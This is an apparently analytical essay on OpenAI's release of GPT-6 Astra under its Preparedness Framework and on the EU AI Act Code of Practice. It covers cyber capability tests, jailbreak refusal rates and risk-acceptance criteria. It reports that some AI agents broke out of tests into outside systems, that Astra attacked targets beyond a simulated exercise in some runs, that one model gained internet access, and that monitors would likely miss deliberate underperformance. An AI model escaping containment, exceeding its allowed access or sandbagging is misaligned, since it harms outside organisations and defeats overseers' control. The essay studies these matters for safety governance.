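On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. Two days earlier it had announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. The framework allows this release because its thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI may release a model at any level once it judges the safeguards good enough. OpenAI therefore had to judge both what Astra could do and how well its safeguards would hold, and the evidence it published is much stronger on capability than on safeguards.

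### What counts as Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two conditions for Critical cyber capability, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can, without human help, build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) at every level of severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that the model can, given only a broad goal, devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

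Several of these words are open to interpretation. "Many" could mean five systems or five hundred. A "hardened" system has extra protections against attack, but the number varies between products and between builds of the same product. "Critical" might cover only power grids and payment networks, or it might include a browser that hospitals and banks use every day. The framework sets indicative scores on automated tests, but the final decision rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence by the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders.

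OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined the zero-day condition more narrowly. It required exploits "across all software projects", so a model that could not break even one project would not have met it. OpenAI later changed "all" to "many", which made the Critical level easier to reach and committed the company to acting sooner.

### Acting before the answer is clear

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI first reported that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. Without waiting for a firmer answer, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and expanded testing of its safeguards. After other OpenAI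 models broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, it also paused some frontier training for two weeks.

The company had taken similar precautions before. In June 2025 it strengthened its biology safeguards as its models approached the High threshold. According to Coulton's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025), it began planning that December as though new models could pose a "high" risk. Two months later it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

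Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It had not established that the model needed these safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

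The argument for acting early is that leaving out necessary safeguards can do much more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose a developer would lose 1 unit through delay and lost business by adding safeguards, while leaving them off a dangerous model would cause 50 units of expected harm. The safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%, so even a developer who is 90% sure that a model is below the threshold should use them.

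Anthropic had a written set of safeguards ready to activate, but OpenAI was less prepared. Its 2025 framework describes in detail what safeguards for High models might look like. For Critical models, it requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, while Astra's rating was still undecided, the company said that its safety rules were outdated and that it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI then released Astra under the existing framework.

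It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own instruction to halt. It held back some large training runs but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large run after setting new safety and security requirements, which it could argue were the missing standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the announcement of 1 September, requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from attacking hardened systems with Astra, and to detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. These goals are sensible, but the announcement does not say how well a safeguard must perform to meet them.

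### The evidence that Astra is Critical

OpenAI's automated tests included ExploitBench, the set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine also used in the Kimi K3 assessment. Each flaw has 16 checkpoints, and OpenAI gave the model five attempts at each flaw. A model that achieves arbitrary code execution on any attempt gets full marks for that flaw. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

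OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra might have learned about these old flaws in training. In one example from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received the description and the fix for a 2023 flaw but failed to build a working exploit. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to take control of the program. Exploiting a known flaw takes skill, but it shows little about whether Astra can find flaws that nobody has described.

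OpenAI therefore built a replacement set of 20 serious flaws in the same engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra achieved arbitrary code execution on these much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with far fewer tokens. The new set addresses the concern that Astra might recall the flaws from training, but its tasks still start from a known flaw, while the Critical definition concerns unknown ones. Astra also discovered two zero-day flaws during the tests and used them in its attacks, which is more relevant to that definition.

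Benchmark scores also depend on what earns credit. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A model gets no credit on ExploitGym for partial progress or for exploiting a flaw other than the intended one.

The table shows how Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol on four other tests in the system card. The security company Irregular ran the first two, and OpenAI ran the last two.

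| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

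The expert-led assessments came closest to testing the definition. OpenAI told Astra to compromise a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. It gave the model the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, additional AI agents that work on parts of the task. OpenAI's experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

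Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then determined that the build it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the version people use, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. If nobody had noticed the difference, OpenAI would have counted the attack on the weaker build as evidence about the official release. Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws in the operating system and build an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine.

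Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with the rating. Astra's successes in Irregular's tests included zero-day flaws affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may use a stricter meaning of "hardened" than OpenAI does, or it may have tested tougher products. OpenAI's own experts reported on only two targets, which is weak evidence for "many".

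A strict reader could therefore rate Astra just below Critical. OpenAI still had good reason to choose the higher rating, because Astra completed whole attacks on its own, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had built only parts of an exploit against hardened software.

### Which version the results describe

OpenAI notes that its published benchmark results for Astra reflect access through Daybreak Blue, its trusted-access programme for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, default Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% through Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming (authorised practice attacks), the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The Critical rating therefore describes a capability that most users cannot reach unless they get past the safeguards.

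Astra is still restricted under Daybreak Blue, and it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of advanced cyber work. OpenAI had reported 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, its specialised model for vetted defenders, on what appears to be the same test. For these requests, a vetted user could get more help from the older, less capable model. Because of these restrictions, results obtained through Daybreak Blue may understate what Astra could do without safeguards.

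At launch, only a small group of "alpha testers" had access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. The company planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the safeguards were neither too loose nor too strict. It acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

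### What a 91.5% refusal rate says about the risk

OpenAI's most prominent safeguard figure comes from a cyber jailbreak test in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used other AI models to write the attacks. It tested Astra and Sol without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the figures measure only how well the models themselves refuse.

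The comparison somewhat favors Astra because the attacker models wrote their prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training. In a separate test, attackers could read Astra's answers and adapt, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra improved on its predecessors in this test too, which is better evidence that its resistance extends to new attacks.

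Even if the refusal rate is accurate, it does not show that the residual risk fell. The share of attacks that got through dropped nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But each success may now help an attacker much more, because Astra can complete cyberattacks that Sol could not. If Astra's help is ten times as dangerous as Sol's and nothing else changes, the risk roughly doubles. Cyber is also the only area in which OpenAI rates Astra Critical, yet Astra's refusal rate was lower for cyber than for any of the biology and violence categories in the same test, where it ranged from 94.7% to 98.3%.

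The classifiers should stop many of the attacks that get past the model, but how many depends on whether the two layers fail on the same requests. Suppose the classifiers catch 80% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 1.7% of attacks get past both, but if every attack that gets past the model also gets past the classifiers, the share stays at 8.5%. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

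Tests of the whole system were more encouraging. Four private red-teaming organisations, which could see some of the system's blocking decisions, found no jailbreak that was serious by OpenAI's criteria. Jailbreaks from earlier models did not produce working exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them. The company accepts that any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

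It is unclear how much time and money an attacker would need to get past Astra's safeguards. One part of OpenAI's automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing time on A100 processors, but an attacker might need more or less than that. The UK's AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. Knowing how long this takes for Astra would reveal more about its residual risk than the refusal rate does. The AISI findings that OpenAI published for Astra instead cover how the model behaves on its own and how easily others can monitor it.

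Astra might cause harm even without a malicious user. AISI gave the model difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so it might behave differently with real systems.

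OpenAI admits that its tests give only a lower bound on Astra's capabilities, that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than Sol's did, and that its monitors would probably miss deliberate underperformance. Missed underperformance would hardly affect the cyber rating, which is already at the top of the scale, but it matters more in biology, where OpenAI kept Astra at High because it scored below the Critical indicators on all four current tests. OpenAI observed hidden underperformance only when it told the model to underperform and avoid detection, so there is no sign that Astra deliberately underperformed in the biology tests.

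### The release standard and who applied it

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI can release a High or Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework does not put a number on "sufficiently", so two people applying it carefully could disagree about whether a given risk is low enough. For an attack causing $200 billion in damage, for example, a yearly chance of one in 1,000 means an expected loss of $200 million a year, while a chance of one in 100,000 means $2 million.

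The framework sets out a procedure rather than a number. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each and how well they work, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the report against the model's capability, the threats and the risk that other companies' models already pose. The group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. A committee of OpenAI's board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

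OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and can act without them. The procedure produces written reasons and some internal challenge, but the people who accept the risk also run the business that gains from the release. For Astra, OpenAI published a summary of the Safeguards Report and withheld details that could help attackers. Outsiders can read much of the test evidence and the conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient, but not an estimate of the residual risk OpenAI accepted.

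The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI did not invoke this clause when it announced Astra's release.

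The US government's contribution is mostly unknown. Altman confirmed to Axios that the administration had reviewed Astra before release. He noted that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it." He did not describe any findings or changes from the review, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, does not mention it. Officials may have asked for stronger safeguards or found nothing to add.

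### How the 2023 rule worked

The original framework's release rule looked much stricter. OpenAI used the same tests to score each model as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It could deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards. OpenAI (2025) still described this rule in a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, two months before replacing it.

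| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical |
| Testing safeguards | Repeat the capability tests with safeguards on | Assess each safeguard and how well it works |
| Condition for release | A score of medium or below with safeguards on | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Developing a Critical model | Allowed if safeguards bring the score down to high | Halted until OpenAI specifies a Critical standard for safeguards |
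| Outside checks | Independent audits of the evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible |

Astra could have been released under the 2023 rule, even with critical underlying capability, if its safeguards worked well enough, because the rule limited the score with safeguards on. The limit was a medium score, which in cybersecurity allowed a model to make attackers substantially more productive, for example by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. Default Astra rarely completes a request for an exploit, so it might have met that limit in ordinary use. But OpenAI had promised to test the "worst known case" with safeguards on, and a good jailbreak could have made the score much higher. Astra with Daybreak Blue would probably have exceeded the limit on capability alone, though the 2023 text counted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible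 safeguard.

In the 2025 revision, OpenAI called its earlier practice of repeating capability tests on the guarded model "flawed". A good argument for that view is that a model can get a low score by refusing every test question, but the score does not show how long the refusals would withstand a determined attacker. OpenAI's tests of Astra are more useful because they examine each safeguard separately.

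The revision also removed the ceiling, though OpenAI could have adopted better safeguard tests and still set a maximum level of risk in advance. It could, for example, have specified the minimum time that a skilled team must need to find a universal jailbreak. The old ceiling was imprecise, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already warned in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 that the policy was vague and relied on the company to honour its spirit. But outsiders could compare the result with the old ceiling, whereas the new wording, "sufficiently minimize", leaves that comparison to OpenAI.

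### Safety cases and models that stay internal

In November 2026 OpenAI described a new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. It had already done something similar with Astra, which had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before most staff could work with it.

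Staged reviews are better than a capability threshold for assessing release risk, because the same model poses different risks at each stage. A safety case has to include reasons why the protections at a given stage are adequate. It also needs a risk acceptance criterion, because a well-organised argument cannot determine how much risk is too much.

The strongest models may not be released publicly. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more capable than the public ones and were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use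 only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Keeping a model internal removes almost all malicious users, and so most of the need for safeguards strong enough for public use. It does much less to prevent the model from taking harmful actions on its own or to stop thieves from stealing its weights. It may also leave a very capable model working inside the company with little outside scrutiny. OpenAI had recently faced the risks of internal models. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one that was still in research gained limited access to the internet.

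## The European Union: judging whether risk is acceptable under the Code of Practice

The European Union's framework for reviewing advanced models is public, unlike the US government's. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how. The Code details the steps of a release decision, but each developer must decide the central question of how much risk is acceptable, write down its answer, and defend it to the AI Office.

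### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate these models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

A risk is systemic under the Act if it meets three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities at or above the level of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must be able to spread widely among the companies and people who build on the model. The first condition becomes harder to meet as the most advanced models improve, so the risk from a model that could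 do serious harm in 2025 may no longer meet it, even though the model can still do that harm.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

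The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) describes the Code as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, though they may choose another. The Commission promised signatories that it would focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code (European Commission, 2025). This does not give them full legal protection, because the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

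Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek are not on the list. Developers that have not signed must still obey the Act if it covers their models. Many signatories are small companies whose models are probably not advanced enough for the safety chapter to matter to them.

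### From a list of risks to a decision

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*. The first is to write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document in which the developer explains how it assesses risks and which risks it will accept. California's law relies on similar documents. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. It can revise the framework later if it records what changed and why, and the text does not rule out revising it after seeing a new model's test results.

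To decide whether to release a model, a signatory first lists the model's risks. Every signatory has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The US executive order of June 2026, by comparison, covered only cyber capability. Signatories also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure or privacy, and write scenarios for how each listed risk could lead to harm.

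To analyse a risk, the developer gathers background information, such as what other models on the market can do, and then tests its own model. It works out how harm could happen and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". This flexibility is reasonable while the science is still developing, but it makes developers' estimates hard to compare, because one company may call a risk "moderate" that another would call "critical".

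For each of the four named risks, the developer defines risk tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current ability. The developer can add other measures to the definitions, including the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. In its framework, the developer also describes the safeguards needed at each tier and predicts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

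Tiers based only on capability would have the same weakness as OpenAI's High and Critical levels, which do not change with the form of release. But Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why that method is sound. For example, a framework could say that a tier 2 model may be released to the public only if a skilled team needs at least a month to find a universal jailbreak. The Code does not require a figure like this, so a signatory might rely on wording as loose as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize", as long as the AI Office accepted the justification.

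The developer then applies its criteria with a safety margin. This margin allows for errors about the model, the tests or the safeguards, unlike the margin in Anthropic's classifiers. Its size depends partly on how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Suppose a developer's tier begins at a 50% success rate on some test, and users of its earlier models eventually did up to 15 percentage points better than its testers had. The developer could then treat the tier as reached at 35%. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no formula or minimum.

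Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must take the necessary steps, such as holding the model back, restricting it, adding safeguards or recalling it. It must then assess the risks again. These requirements apply even to an internal model that the signatory never plans to sell.

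Finally, the developer justifies its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. The report compares the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities with the risk once safeguards are in place, which is close to the distinction between underlying and available capability. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. The developer has to revise the report if something seriously undermines the justification. It normally revises the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

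The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code has no approval step, so officials may first read the full justification after the public has started using the model.

### Release method, expected use and likely attackers

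The Code's possible sources of risk include the release strategy, the number of users, how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards, and how many malicious people might use the model, along with their skills and motives. These are roughly the inputs to the simple formula for expected attacks. The safeguards must withstand attack under the chosen form of release. The Code suggests limiting access to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and not offering the weights for download at first.

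Expected use affects the capability tests too. If a developer plans to sell a model as part of a coding agent that can run programs, it has to test the model with comparable tools. Testers must also match likely misusers' skill at eliciting the model's capabilities, so a scenario involving a lone amateur requires less of them than one involving a criminal group with its own software.

Developers choose those scenarios, and the choice can change a test result. The Safety and Security chapter is much more specific about attackers who try to steal a model. One standard attacker is roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The chapter has no such profile for people who misuse a model through its ordinary interface, so one developer can test against amateurs while another tests against experts.

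The more the decision relies on safeguards, the more thoroughly they should be tested. A model like Claude Fable 5 would therefore need far more thorough safeguard tests, including jailbreak attempts, than a model with little dangerous ability.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

Developers release many small updates, and a full set of outside tests for each would be wasteful. The Code therefore reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. For instance, the developer can skip independent evaluation of that risk.

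A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the chapter was published, or if it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, including its weights, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. In practice, these conditions mostly limit developers to their own earlier models. They usually cannot justify a release by pointing to a rival's closed model, which they could do if they chose their own baseline for marginal risk.

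The new model then has to pass three checks. The developer must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. It must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. And nothing else known about it, including its safeguards, should make it materially more dangerous. An update with the same test scores but weaker classifiers could therefore fail the last check.

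Small increases in risk can still add up over a series of updates, as they did in the example of four open-weight models. A model that qualifies still goes through the developer's own assessment, so it can apparently become the reference for the next model. A developer could prevent the build-up by comparing every update with the original model, but the Code does not require this.

### When outsiders have to test the model

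Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, the developer must have independent outside evaluators test it. Evaluators are independent if they do not rely on the developer for money, operations or management, and the developer does not control their conclusions. They also need technical skill, good information security and expertise in the risk. These requirements do not determine what access evaluators get in practice, as Charnock and colleagues found.

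The second exception applies if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that would only narrowly pass might therefore have to add safeguards or wait. How often developers can use this exception depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office has held a workshop on that question, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

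An unfavourable finding from outside evaluators does not block a release. The developer has to tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' work influenced its decision, and include any of their reports that it can share. After release, it must also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. It normally cannot delay them from publishing their findings by more than 30 business days.

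### One model, two releases

In this invented example, a developer has a model that can carry out cyberattacks. Under the developer's framework, a model reaches cyber tier 2 if it completes at least half its attacks on a simulated company network, and tier 3 if it does the same against a hardened one. A tier 2 release is acceptable if the developer expects it to cause fewer than 10 extra serious attacks a year, after applying the safety margin. The model completes six of ten attacks on the ordinary network and none on the hardened one, so the developer places it in tier 2.

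The developer considers two ways of releasing it.

| Step | Public interface with classifiers | Trusted access only |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | A stranger gets past the classifiers | A vetted user is dishonest, or a thief takes over an account |
| Elicitation to match | Mostly amateurs, with some experts | Security professionals with their own tools |
| Risk tier | 2 | 2 |
| Safeguards to test | Refusals, classifiers, account bans | Vetting, account security, logging |
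| What the margin has to cover | A universal jailbreak that spreads online | Vetting that misses more people than expected |
| What would undo the justification | A jailbreak the developer cannot fix quickly | Repeated misuse by approved users |

Two careful assessors then estimate the risk. They agree that the public interface would attract 2,000 malicious users, and that the model raises an attacker's chance of success by five percentage points. Testers have found one narrow jailbreak, which the developer has fixed, and the assessors disagree about how well the safeguards will now work. The first thinks the fix will hold and estimates that 2% of attackers will get through. The second expects variations on the same jailbreak and estimates 4%. For trusted access, both assume that no misuse is blocked. The first expects 20 misused accounts and the second expects 40.

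They also choose different safety margins. The first doubles the estimate, because the developer's past estimates were never wrong by more than a factor of two. The second triples it, because the developer has never released a model this capable, so its past accuracy may not carry over.

| Release | Assessor | Expected extra attacks | Margin | Result | Below 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | First | 2 | × 2 | 4 | Yes |
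| Public interface | Second | 4 | × 3 | 12 | No |
| Trusted access | First | 1 | × 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Trusted access | Second | 2 | × 3 | 6 | Yes |

Both assessors would approve trusted access, but only the first would approve the public interface. Their estimates and margins differ modestly, and each difference is easy to defend, but the decision changes only when they are combined. The public release comes to 8 with the second assessor's estimate and the first's margin, and to 6 with the first's estimate and the second's margin, so it would still be approved in either case.

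Assessors could also disagree about the tier. Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, so the model might belong in tier 1. Alternatively, professionals with better tools might get the model through the hardened network, which would put it in tier 3. Assessors can agree on the score if the tier is measurable, but they can still argue about whether the test was hard enough and the testers tried hard enough.

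If the developer offered both forms of access at once, it would have to consider them together, because all the versions that contribute to a risk count as one model under the Code. The first assessor's total would then be 6 and the second's 18.

The choice of limit affects the result at least as much as these disagreements do. If the developer had set the limit at 3 extra attacks instead of 10, both assessors would have rejected the public interface, and the second would also have rejected trusted access. Nothing in the Code determines whether 3 or 10 is the right limit. Either assessor could write a report that includes everything the Code requires, and the AI Office would have to decide whether the reasoning was good enough.

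### The Commission's powers and their first use

The AI Office had to rely on developers' cooperation until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Gao (2026) lists these powers by article in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

| Power | Article of the AI Act | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | 91 | Requests to more than 30 companies |
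| Evaluate a model and demand access to it | 92 | None announced |
| Order corrective measures, up to withdrawal or recall | 93 | None announced |
| Impose fines | 101 | None announced |

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). WSGR Data Advisor warns that a developer can face enforcement solely for ignoring a request, giving false information or refusing access to a model. This gives the AI Office some leverage even when it cannot show that a release was too risky.

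The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

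On 11 September, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside organisations, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

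These cases may not show how the Commission would judge a release, because the agents escaped during testing. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Commission can reply that both companies signed the Code, which covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and commits them to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. That reply is a good argument about what the companies promised but a weaker one about the Commission's legal power, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

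### Should developers set their own limits?

The drafters considered a more prescriptive approach. In the third draft of the Code, in March 2025, they removed key performance indicators and asked developers to define for themselves when a risk becomes acceptable, according to Lexis+ (2025). They kept that arrangement in the final version.

A company that sets its own limit on acceptable risk has a reason to make it lax, because it has a product to sell. Even honest developers will choose different limits, so one company may expose the public to a risk that another would refuse to take. The Code's definitions only partly solve these problems. Criteria have to be "appropriate", and one way to show this is to follow best practice, which the Code defines as what providers of these models accept among themselves. If they all set lax limits, a lax limit could count as best practice. The Code also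 often holds developers to the "state of the art", a higher standard that includes outside research, but this standard is easier to apply to a testing method than to a decision about how many attacks are tolerable.

The reply is that fixed limits would soon be out of date. In July 2025, the drafting chairs were already asking the Commission to revise the Act's computing threshold. Limits based on test scores would go out of date even faster. Within two months of the Kimi K3 assessment, GPT-6 Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, so a legal limit based on that benchmark could not have distinguished Astra from a more dangerous model.

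This is a strong argument against writing test scores into law, but a weaker one against setting a limit on harm. The numerical limit used in aviation does not depend on how engineers build the aircraft. Regulators could likewise decide how much added risk of a mass-casualty attack they will tolerate and leave developers to show that their models stay below that limit.

Such a limit would still achieve less than it seems to, because AI developers lack the decades of failure data that aviation regulators have. A developer has to guess the number of malicious users, and can get below almost any limit by choosing favourable assumptions. Developers would therefore need common assumptions by the time the limit is set. The AI Office is well placed to develop these because it receives reports from many developers and can see where the reports differ. It also chairs a taskforce of signatories meant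 to keep their use of the Code consistent. The drafting chairs wanted the Office to issue continuing guidance and review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years.

### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

A system that lets developers set their own criteria needs a regulator with enough experts to challenge them. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. The drafting chairs had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act.

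A rough calculation shows the shortfall's possible effect. Suppose ten developers each send four Model Reports a year, and checking each one properly takes four people six weeks. That is 960 person-weeks a year. A unit of 36 people who each work 44 weeks a year has 1,584 person-weeks, so checking the reports would take about 60% of its time, leaving about 40% for all other work, including testing models and investigating incidents.

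The AI Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most panel members work at universities, so they can advise on difficult cases but can't replace full-time evaluators. Tools for complaints and whistleblowers may bring in information that developers leave out of their reports.

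Critics doubt that this is enough. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described continuing criticism of how fast enforcement was moving and how well it was resourced. The drafting chairs thought the Commission's hiring rules were part of the problem. They pointed to the UK's AISI, which had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly, hiring quickly and paying far more than government usually does.

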